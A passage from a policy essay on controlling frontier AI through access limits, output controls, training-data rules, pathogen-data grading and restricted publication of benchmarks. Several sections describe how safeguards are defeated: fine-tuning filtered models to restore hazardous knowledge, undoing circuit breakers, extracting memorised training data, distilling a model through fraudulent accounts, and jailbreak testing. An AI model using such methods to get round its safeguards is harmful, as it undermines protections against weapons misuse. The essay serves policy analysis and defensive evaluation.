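If Congress settled the legal question in the government's favour, controlling access would have a clear advantage over controlling weights because mistakes could be reversed. Anthropic withdrew two models from its customers in one evening and restored one of them to the public eighteen days later. Access controls would also cover users whom weight controls miss, such as the group that misused Anthropic's coding agent.

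Nationality is a bad basis for controlling access to a running model, because a developer usually knows a customer's email address and payment card but has never seen their passport. A spy can lie about his nationality, while an honest law firm with staff in Canada will follow the rule, or lose access when the developer stops trying to check customers' nationality. The rule therefore inconveniences many harmless people before it stops a dangerous one, unless the developer shuts the service for everybody.

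Shutting down the service also hampers security work, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. Dawn reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Companies and governments in allied countries had lost access without warning. Rozenshtein adds that excluding foreign employees could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

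*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. It says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. The risk is real for everyday work, since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. The argument is weaker for the most advanced hacking, because K3 was still well behind the leading US models in July. A control limited to the most advanced hacking ability would give buyers less reason to switch.

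The two sides disagree less than their quarrel suggested. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and complained that this order followed no such process. The critics also object mainly to how the government acted. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no standard way to assess a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who was impatient with Anthropic and thought that a company that kept describing its product as a weapon should not be surprised when a government believed it.

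The events of June suggest two more limited approaches. One is to license named recipients, as the government did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. A government can vet that many firms, but not the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, had access to Fable 5.

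For a product that popular, the government could instead set conditions for the developer, such as tested safeguards, monitoring and prompt reports of misuse. The June dispute ended roughly this way. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and accepted that the filter would also block harmless programming requests more often. Such conditions would protect Americans as well as foreigners. They would resemble product safety rules more than export controls, and Congress would probably have to write them.

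Mayer Brown suggests that, if the government prefers to stay with export law, BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in its temporary series of control-list entries. Developers could then see whether their models were affected. The four House members had asked for much the same thing.

### Controlling the answers

A government could also leave access uncontrolled and control only particular answers. In the Ohio factory example, it would require a licence for the parts but not for the machine tool. This fits existing law much better, because an answer does go to the user and may itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack could arguably count. The June order did not take this approach. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick named the models themselves and did not specify any controlled item that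 their answers would help anyone make.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether current models produce answers of this kind, and described the results in Just Security. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under the ITAR to question publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence article on the US Munitions List. The questions were direct and didn't try to get past safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

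This was a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that developers have a legal problem than that foreign armies have gained much. The institute reports no rate, so a model that gave one such answer counts the same as a model that gave fifty. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct, and a plausible but wrong design for a radar component may not be information "required" for anything. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid providing a guide to evading the ITAR, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The published account doesn't compare the answers with what a patient engineer could find in a library.

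Some of those answers may have repeated public material, which the law does not control. The institute argues that the exclusions will not cover everything. A model can combine facts from many sources into guidance that nobody has published. An answer to one user is also a private message, even when anyone in the world may use the model.

### Who is the exporter?

An exporter has to hold the licence, and the EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. When a user in China asks a US model for help with a guidance system, the user is the recipient and so can't be the exporter. The Law Reform Institute concludes that the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that built the model, runs it and lets the user in. That company decides which safeguards to install and whom to serve.

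Export controls are hard to apply to model outputs because a developer, unlike an engineer who emails a drawing, does not know what the output will contain until the model has written it. The institute replies that control need not be perfect, and that being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse the developer. This seems the right reading of a law that imposes civil liability without fault, but as policy it makes a company answerable for judgements it has no practical means of making.

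To apply export controls to a model's outputs, the company running it would need to classify each answer as it appeared and know the user's nationality and location. Specialists can spend hours classifying a single document. A filter that blocked everything close to a controlled subject would shut out many students and engineers, because the control lists cover much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing. If the company does nothing, it risks breaking the law.

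The institute's account covers only companies that run their own models. If a US start-up builds a design assistant on another company's model and sells it abroad, the start-up chooses the customers and the model's developer sets most of the safeguards, so either could arguably be the exporter. With an open-weight model, a user abroad may generate the answer on his own computer, in which case no US company sends it.

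The institute recommends that agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, expect imperfect compliance, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This seems the most workable version of output control. The State Department and BIS would have to say in advance which subjects matter most and what a developer must do about them. The institute found that neither had given authoritative guidance.

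### Distillation

Output controls apply to one answer at a time, but distillation depends on a very large number of answers, almost all of them harmless. Someone who wants to copy a stronger model writes prompts that cover the abilities they want, sends them to that model, discards the poor answers, and trains their own model to imitate the rest. They end up with a different set of weights, without ever obtaining the originals. Their model behaves similarly on the kinds of task the prompts covered, but may do much worse on others.

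Compliance Hub, a website on corporate compliance, reports that Anthropic alleged to the US Senate that operators linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba, had held 28.8 million conversations with its models through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If each conversation produced a thousand tokens of answers, which is only a guess, the total would be about 29 billion tokens. That is less than a five-hundredth of the training text for the trillion-parameter model described earlier, too little to replace ordinary training, but it could still be a large and useful set of worked examples for a model that already has general knowledge. At Fable 5's prices, those answers would cost about $1.4 million, far less than paying experts to write them.

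Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and the number of conversations does not show how much Alibaba's models improved. But Anthropic has taken the threat seriously enough to change its product. VKTR, a technology news site, reports that Fable 5 reroutes some distillation requests to the older Opus 4.8, so that copiers get answers from a weaker model.

The US government has not relied on distillation in the same way. The reported reason for the June order was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the argument about copying came from Harvard Law Review. Existing law would not help much to prevent such copying. A thousand good answers about French grammar, for example, are not "required" for any listed product. Once 4E091 is gone, probably no entry covers a large general model that such answers could help someone develop.

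A new licence requirement might not help either, because people who open fraudulent accounts are already hiding from the company. On Anthropic's figures, each account had about 1,150 conversations, or six or seven a day if spread over six months. A busy programmer might have as many, so a limit on each customer's use would not have caught these accounts. Anthropic would have had to link them, for example through payment details or similar prompts, and a licensing officer in Washington could not do that.

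## Should training data be controlled?

The answers that Anthropic says fraudulent accounts took from it were valuable to the copier as training data. Some researchers think export policy should pay more attention to data of every kind, and that governments have focused too much on how large models are and who holds their weights.

### The case for looking at data

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that export controls on AI will have little effect unless they deal with training data. In their view, the distinctive part of an AI system is what it has learned from that data. Researchers developed the basic neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s, and a government could hardly restrict the software or hardware without also restricting much of ordinary computing.

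Khlaaf and colleagues are mainly concerned about what armed forces call ISTAR: intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They think the debate about proliferation has concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the systems that armies already use to find people. They point to Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza. Both relied on personal data, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that such error-prone systems contributed to the heavy civilian death toll. Neither is a large general model, but companies now offer general models for similar work.

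An advertising company may use data on where a phone spends each night to choose which local shops to advertise. A hostile army could use the same data to find an officer's home. A general model trained on such data could reveal some of it to users. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest explicit restrictions on data that supports intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), and ask policymakers to consider keeping personal data out of commercial training sets. They would also extend any limit on transfers of personal data to models trained on it.

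*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar position by arguing against thresholds for model size and computing power. It compares two models that outline objects in photographs, which can help to assess damaged buildings or pick targets. Google's PaliGemma has 3 billion parameters and scores 73.4 out of 100 on a common benchmark. UniLSeg, from two universities and the Chinese company ByteDance, scores 81.7 with 170 million parameters, about one eighteenth as many.

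This is good evidence that a parameter count is a poor measure of what a model can do, but weaker evidence about data. Gupta and colleagues took the scores from published work on two models with different designs. Nobody held the design fixed while changing the data, so UniLSeg's lead may come from its architecture.

More generally, they hypothesize that a model must first be large enough to produce the right kind of output, such as grammatical sentences, but after that gains more from better data than from greater size. In their extreme example, a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare may never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

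### From influence to licensing

Training data shapes what a model can do, but that alone doesn't mean governments should license it. Textbooks shape what engineers can do, and almost nobody wants to license them. Requiring a licence for a dataset keeps an ability from a foreign recipient only if the ability depends on identifiable data, the recipient cannot cheaply find or make a substitute, and the data has not already spread in another form.

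The missile contractor's labelled images of tanks meet these conditions, and the existing legal test for curated datasets would probably cover them anyway. General web text does not meet them, since anyone can collect it. Commercial location data is an intermediate case. A foreign government can't easily gather it from American phones, but many companies hold it and any of them might sell it.

Some of a model's abilities don't come from any particular document. Gupta and colleagues distinguish retrieval, in which a model returns information it has received, from derivation, in which it combines separate pieces of information into something new. For example, a model might work out how to build a toy rocket by combining concepts from a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook. Controlling data can prevent retrieval but does little to prevent derivation, because neither textbook is an obvious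 candidate for an export licence. As models get better at derivation, the case for controlling data gets weaker, except where a model needs a measurement that it can't work out by reasoning.

Neither group makes export licensing its main remedy. Gupta and colleagues mostly want developers to curate and document their datasets, and regulators to apply existing laws on classified, personal and illegal material. Curation has the practical advantage of working before anyone has paid for a training run. Khlaaf and colleagues want further restrictions on exports of both data and models, but leave open whether export law or other legislation should impose them. They also admit that applying restrictions to commercial models is probably an "existential" challenge, because those models have often already learned from personal data.

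*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Progress in AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, so an agreement that limited only computing power would let progress continue through the other two. Scher's 28 candidate measures include inspecting training data for prohibited improvements and preventing the spread of algorithms and data. But he ranks the measures within each group by priority, and preventing the spread of algorithms and data comes last in its group. His argument also assumes that the participating states have all agreed to stop, whereas an export control leaves every other country free to collect its own data.

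### The bulk-data rule

US law already restricts two relevant kinds of data. Military technical data needs a licence, and Khlaaf and colleagues accept that the US Munitions List may already cover the data behind some AI weapons. Personal data comes under a newer rule, which the Justice Department administers separately from the export regulations.

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), often called the bulk-data rule, took effect on 8 April 2025. It concerns six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also concerns "covered persons", such as residents of those countries and companies in which the countries or their residents own at least half. A dataset counts as bulk if it includes more than the following:

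| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

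When a dataset combines categories, the lowest threshold applies. A set of 5,000 health records is below the threshold for health data, but adding a face scan of each patient puts it above the lower threshold for face scans. Removing the names doesn't exempt the data, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

The rule bans selling bulk data, or access to it, to the six countries and to covered persons. It also bans any commercial arrangement that gives them bulk human 'omic data or the biological samples from which they could derive it. A company may give them other bulk data through a contract for services, a job or an investment only if it meets set security requirements. It may sell bulk data to a business in another country if the contract forbids resale to the six.

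Residence usually matters more than nationality under the rule. A Chinese citizen in Ohio counts as a US person, and a Russian citizen who lives in Germany is normally not covered unless he works for a covered company or a government of concern. The deemed-export rule, by contrast, depends mainly on citizenship.

A *Wired* investigation cited by the Department of Justice shows why the government worries about location data. Its reporters obtained location records for phones in Germany from a US data broker. The records included 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, which reportedly stores US nuclear weapons. With such records, the reporters could map entrances to bases and follow staff on their routines outside. They did not need an AI model, so the harm Khlaaf and colleagues fear does not depend on AI, though AI would make the analysis easier to repeat for thousands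 of bases.

A dataset of 189 devices can be dangerous even though it is far below the threshold of 1,000. The rule sets no minimum for a second category, government-related data. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) points out that the rule therefore covers any transfer of such data to the six countries or to covered persons.

The rule exempts work under US government grants, clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a drug. An American scientist may also exchange bulk genetic data with a co-author in China while they write a paper, provided neither pays the other. If a Chinese university gives the American a grant that requires the data in return, the transfer becomes a sale. This distinction sensibly protects ordinary collaboration, but it also allows the same file to reach the same laboratory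 lawfully if nobody pays for it.

### Does the rule cover models?

Before the final rule was issued, Khlaaf and colleagues criticised the presidential order behind it for not covering AI models, even though people can extract training data from a model by questioning it. The final rule partly addresses this criticism. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, the American subsidiary of a company based in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. If the chatbot can reproduce the records and the subsidiary knows or should know this, selling the subscription to the parent is a prohibited sale of data. In another example, a subsidiary licenses an advertising algorithm so that its parent can extract the personal data inside it, which the department treats as evasion.

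The rule therefore covers a model that can disclose its training data, but not every model trained on such data. For example, a model might learn from location records how soldiers move around their bases, and apply this to a new base without reproducing any record. That model seems to be outside the rule, although it might be more useful to an enemy than the records.

This gap makes sense because the rule is meant to protect Americans from exploitation, not to limit what foreign AI systems can do. The rule doesn't cover photographs of Brazilian faces, though a million of them would train a recognition system about as well as a million photographs of American faces. It also doesn't cover most of the text used to train large language models. According to *New U.S. Regulations Impose Significant Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*, it excludes data that is lawfully public through government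 records or widely distributed media.

A government that wants to limit recognition systems would do better to name them on a control list. SIPRI suggests that an entry for facial recognition could include technical parameters, which would also make the training data and models easier to classify.

### Grading pathogen data

Data controls are most likely to limit a dangerous ability when they cover biological data, because for small biological models, measurements are scarcer than computing power. Yet the bulk-data rule does not cover virus genomes, although it protects the genomes of a hundred Americans.

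Biological models also lack a safeguard that chatbots have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request. Their developers have to rely on external controls, such as limits on access and on training data.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose grading data by what it could teach a model. They note that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Their scale has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

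| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans) | Managed, with records of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect | Users with accredited identities |
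| BDL-3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance |

The scale depends on the idea that functional data, which links a virus's genes to its behaviour, is more dangerous than a bare genetic sequence. Cells and organisms are complicated, so a virus's behaviour should be hard to predict from its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may be wrong. Several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, developers won't need the data protected by the strictest levels. The data they need will be at BDL-1, and public databases already hold a great deal of it.

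This is a serious problem because Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling only newly created data. Recalling data that is already public would be futile. The controls would become more useful as laboratories produced larger and better sets of measurements, but they might do little to limit what a model can learn from today's databases.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would turn the scale into rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want these rules to be specific enough for a scientist to apply without much judgement, for example by naming the family of viruses, the traits measured and the quantity of data. They are reacting to an existing US policy that depends on whether an experiment can be "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which honest scientists may disagree about. Their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase, though, so the Board would have to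 make them much more specific.

### Experiments that left the data out

Some developers have voluntarily excluded hazardous data, and their results help show how much a model's abilities depend on that data. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, removed viral proteins from its training data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that its scores on virus-related benchmarks fell noticeably. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

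Evo 2's weights are open, so other people could try to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. A team that included some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting sequences from human viruses held out of the fine-tuning data, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But the team compared the fine-tuned model only with the filtered one. Measuring how much of the lost ability returned would require a comparison with a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data.

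In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison using language models. They trained several models with the same design, size (6.9 billion parameters) and amount of text (550 billion tokens), and changed only the data. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, they searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. The search flagged 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase.

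WMDP-Bio is a public biology benchmark whose questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on it when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their general knowledge and reasoning did not measurably suffer. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering worked less well than circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous subjects.

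Filtering held up much better when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subjects. This took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models still showed little of the missing knowledge, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

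These results seem to conflict with those from Evo 2, but the two teams attacked different kinds of model and measured different things. This attack was also small, using 305 million tokens, or about 1/1,800 of the original training. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter had removed about 42 billion tokens from the main phase, so the attackers put back less than 1 per cent of that amount. Much of the removed text was harmless, but an attacker with more data and computing power could go much further.

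The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of danger. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original multiple-choice questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions. When they trained the models on deliberately false biology, the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. A high score on such a test therefore falls far short of showing the ability to make a weapon.

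Models trained on filtered data still answered well when the user supplied a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for such a passage could also just read it, so the model may add little.

All these attacks need the missing data. Someone who wants to restore Evo 2's knowledge of viruses needs suitable sequences, and someone who wants a language model to explain a dangerous paper has to find the paper. Bloomfield and colleagues' best argument may therefore be that if only vetted researchers can get the data an attacker would use for fine-tuning, a developer who has left that data out can publish the model's weights with less risk. Controls on a small amount of data could then help keep models open. The text that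 O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack is already under a light control of this kind, because its creators share it only with people who register.

### Classifying ordinary text

O'Brien and colleagues' filter needed little computing. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips, and its second stage, in which a small model rechecked flagged documents, used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. This might suggest that a government could ask exporters of large datasets to classify them the same way.

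The error rate makes this much less attractive. In the final phase of training, the small model cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. A developer can tolerate such mistakes, since losing a harmless article about vaccines does almost no harm. Under export law, each flagged document could require a licence application, and the developer could be penalised for any that were missed. Gupta and colleagues also note that the largest datasets contain billions or trillions of items, far too many for people to check, and that keyword filters are insensitive to context.

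The exclusion for published information would also remove most of these documents from the regulations, however accurately an exporter classified them. It makes sense for developers to filter general training text before training, but requiring licences to export it would create a lot of paperwork and withhold very little.

### Recovering data from a model

A control on data could also fail because large models memorise some of their training data and repeat it in response to the right prompt. In one case that Gupta and colleagues cite, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce the personal details of dozens of people. Models are more likely to memorise unusual items and duplicates than typical ones, so a developer can't make a few sensitive records safe by mixing them with a lot of harmless text. A general model might therefore memorise a rare record about a pathogen.

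Khlaaf and colleagues add that some attacks need only ordinary access to a hosted model. With that access, an attacker can test whether a particular record was in the training data, or extract records. Attempts to make a model forget a record can make that record easier to reconstruct. They conclude that arguing about whether to publish weights is futile.

That conclusion is too strong. The personal details of a few dozen people are a tiny part of a training set, and an attacker who recovers them has not recovered the model. The same attacks would also undermine controls on datasets, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, so they give no reason to prefer dataset controls to weight controls. They are a better argument for leaving sensitive records out of training.

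How serious a leak is depends on the type of data. One recovered record can be enough to blackmail someone, but a handful of fragments would be of little use to a developer of a biological model, who needs thousands of consistent measurements. However, a recipient who has the weights of a model trained on those measurements doesn't need to recover them. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from taking away the raw weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data.

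### Licences or supervised access

Once a licensed recipient has a copy of a dataset, nobody can recall it. A licence requirement also applies only to foreigners, although an American could misuse pathogen data just as easily.

The exclusion for published information is an even greater obstacle, because most scientists are expected to publish their work. To address this, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the lead researcher classify the data before collecting any of it, and that a committee review the decision. The rules would bind private companies as well as recipients of government grants. This would interfere with science much more than requiring an export licence would, and restrictions on publication would probably face the free-speech objections that encryption controls once did.

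They recommend trusted research environments for the most hazardous levels. An approved researcher sends a program to the secure computer that holds the data, and takes away only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. The operator can record what each user does, limit how much anyone can extract, and plant decoy records that reveal misuse. The operator can also close an account, which makes data held this way more like a hosted model than an exported file.

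This arrangement can base access on vetting rather than nationality, so a vetted virologist in Brazil could use the data but an unvetted American could not. It would not stop a foreign state from recruiting someone who passes the vetting, but that person would leave with checked results and would find it hard to take the whole dataset.

The costs could be high, because large AI training runs would need secure clusters of advanced chips. Existing environments have been proven in health research but not for training runs of this size. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Some of the technical tools are also immature. Editing a leaked dataset may remove the hidden marks used to trace it, and it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout the research process.

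Delay could do as much harm as expense. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already uses committees to decide who may see human genetic data. These committees can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee a deadline and an independent appeal. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then saves lives.

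Licensing remains the better tool for the missile contractor's tank images because few companies and no outside scientists need them, and the main worry is that a foreign army will get them. Supervised access suits pathogen data better because the people who need it work in many countries and the danger may come from an individual in any of them. But if a laboratory in another country publishes the same measurements, supervising access in the United States will not protect them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

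## How sensitive are benchmarks and evaluation results?

Evaluators have to write questions and correct answers to test whether a model can explain how to make a virus spread more easily, so a biology benchmark may contain a little of the data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict. Most evaluation material is far less sensitive.

Suppose a laboratory has run the benchmark of 400 chemistry questions mentioned at the start. It then holds at least six kinds of material:

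| Material | What a hostile reader could learn | What others lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Which model is worth using, copying or stealing | Regulators can't compare models or notice a sudden jump in ability |
| Test questions | Which steps experts consider difficult or decisive | Researchers can't judge whether the test measures what its makers claim |
| Answer key | The answers, if they are not already in a library | Researchers can't find mistakes in the key or rerun the test |
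| Testing methods | How to get the most out of a model, or make it look weak | Readers can't tell a weak model from a weak test |
| Full transcripts | Any dangerous answer the model gave, and how the tester got it | Auditors can't check the scoring |
| Reports of specific weaknesses | How to defeat a safeguard that is in use | Developers can't repair the fault or look for it in their own models |

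The rows are only roughly in order of sensitivity. A question can reveal more than its answer if it shows where a long process usually goes wrong, and an answer key may contain only textbook information.

A benchmark score contains little information. A test of 400 questions has 401 possible scores, so the score conveys less than nine bits. A list of the questions the model got right conveys up to 400 bits, and a folder of transcripts can contain millions.

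A criminal could still use a score to choose a model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives the results of four open-weight models on WMDP, the public benchmark whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used. The biology scores range from 78.1 to 86.4 per cent, and the top two models are a tenth of a point apart. Publishing these scores reveals almost nothing, because anyone can download the models and the questions and run the test themselves. A thief can't test a private model's weights before stealing them, so a published score might help him decide whether to try, though he could usually learn as much from the developer's advertising.

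### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for accuracy

An evaluator may keep a question secret because the answer is dangerous or because a future model might be trained on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can appear more capable than it is when its training data resembles the test. Even a test with harmless answers, such as one on French grammar, needs protection from this.

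These two kinds of secrecy keep material from different people. To prevent training on a test, the evaluator must keep the answers from the developer, even if it is a friendly company in the same city. When the worry is misuse, the developer may be the first who should see them. Export controls could help only with misuse, because an American company that trains on the answers spoils the test as much as a Chinese one does. Secrecy to keep a test accurate is also unnecessary once the test goes out of use, but dangerous answers can still be misused after that.

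SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has rules for both benchmarks and evaluation results. It created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures a model's knowledge of practical virology, including what specialists learn in the lab. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio published a paper on VCT but keeps several other biology benchmarks private and licenses evaluations to several leading laboratories.

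SecureBio's rules for accuracy apply to every assessment it conducts, including those that use VCT. When it runs a private test for a developer, it does not share the solutions or scoring information. It reports only summary statistics, so that the developer can't work on the particular tasks its model failed. It adds distinctive strings of text to its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' results on those with their results on the rest.

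Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of 300 shared tasks right but only 55 per cent of 100 secret ones. If the two sets are equally hard, the 25-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model has probably seen some of the shared tasks. A six-point gap would be only weak evidence that it had.

SecureBio removes dangerous material from its public reports. To decide what to remove, it uses either an existing list of subjects that models should refuse to discuss or advice from academics, civil society and governments. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not embarrassing results. SecureBio also tells readers whether the missing material would change its conclusions, which is useful because they couldn't otherwise tell whether a redaction was important. It also takes legal advice on export controls.

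### Screening the questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a benchmark that anyone could use. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, they complained that existing tests of hazardous knowledge were private, which kept outside researchers from working on ways to reduce the risk. They spent more than $200,000 on 4,157 multiple-choice questions (3,668 in later papers) about biology, chemistry and computer security.

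The benchmark's questions cover knowledge that comes before the most dangerous facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. Questions about the dangerous facts themselves would have taught those facts to readers. A model that has none of the knowledge tested probably can't help with a weapon, but one that has all of it may still be unable to put it together. The score is therefore more useful to a defender checking that a model is safe than to an attacker looking for one that can help.

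Experts in each field then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues dropped every flagged question at once. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked each question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers assessed whether publication would comply with US export controls, including the ITAR and the EAR.

The legal check mattered partly because some contributors worked at universities in India, Japan and Israel. The EAR's allowance for drafts shared with foreign co-authors does not cover questions that the group decides to withhold. The questions withheld after screening may therefore have been the only part of WMDP that still needed classifying, if a multiple-choice question can be "technology" at all.

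Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions in this way, then tested two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, on both the public and the withheld questions. They tested each model before and after applying a method that makes it forget hazardous knowledge, and each time its accuracy on the two sets was similar. This suggests that a screened benchmark can measure nearly as much as an unscreened one, which is the best argument for screening. The evidence comes from only two models, though, both small by today's standards.

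The forgetting method cut the smaller model's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent (guessing scores 25), and publishing the questions also let other researchers test rival methods on them. Outsiders could look for flaws in the questions too, such as the shortcut of always choosing the longest answer, which would have been much harder to find in a private test.

Later benchmarks release less. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 107 evaluations, but the public can see only two paired examples, so outsiders mostly have to trust its makers. But the plan in *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of what models reveal about dangerous biomedical subjects, includes open release of the scoring rules, the analysis code, the overall results and descriptions of all 24 scenarios, with placeholders for the dangerous details. Outsiders could then check the design and the calculations without being able to repeat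 the whole test.

### Withholding a number because it may be wrong

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, faced a harder decision about what to publish from its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall grade for each of eight open-weight models, how often the models as a group gave unsafe answers on each subject, and how well each broad type of attack worked against the group. MLCommons withheld the prompts, the code, the particular attacks and any results showing which model was weakest on which subject. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers.

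Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. They expect never to publish anything more detailed than group results for weapons of mass destruction. They gave the sexual exploitation of children equal scrutiny, but MLCommons intends to publish results for each model later because child safety specialists said these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

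MLCommons is withholding results for now because they aren't reliable enough. The software that judges the answers makes more mistakes than MLCommons wants, and each subject has only 24 starting prompts. If a model answered 6 of 24 prompts unsafely, its true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 47 per cent. A misleading figure could harm a company or reassure a regulator who ought to be worried. This is a good reason to withhold a result, but it has nothing to do with foreign adversaries and will no longer apply once the measurement improves.

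### What official testers publish

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), the UK institute now called AISI said it would publish only a selection of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could manipulate the tests. The document reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 to 60 per cent in two years. It also reported that users had broken through models' safeguards immediately with basic techniques, but it did not print the prompts. These findings could alert a minister to the risks but would be of little use to someone planning a poisoning.

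When AISI published its first test results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow instead of naming them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers could not tell which companies had made the models, or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. Withholding the names stopped thieves from using the results to identify the best model, but it also stopped customers from identifying the safest. AISI has since published results for named models, including tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It still says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research aims.

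Some groups see more of AISI's findings than the public does. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings inform AISI's work with AI companies, national security partners and its counterparts abroad.

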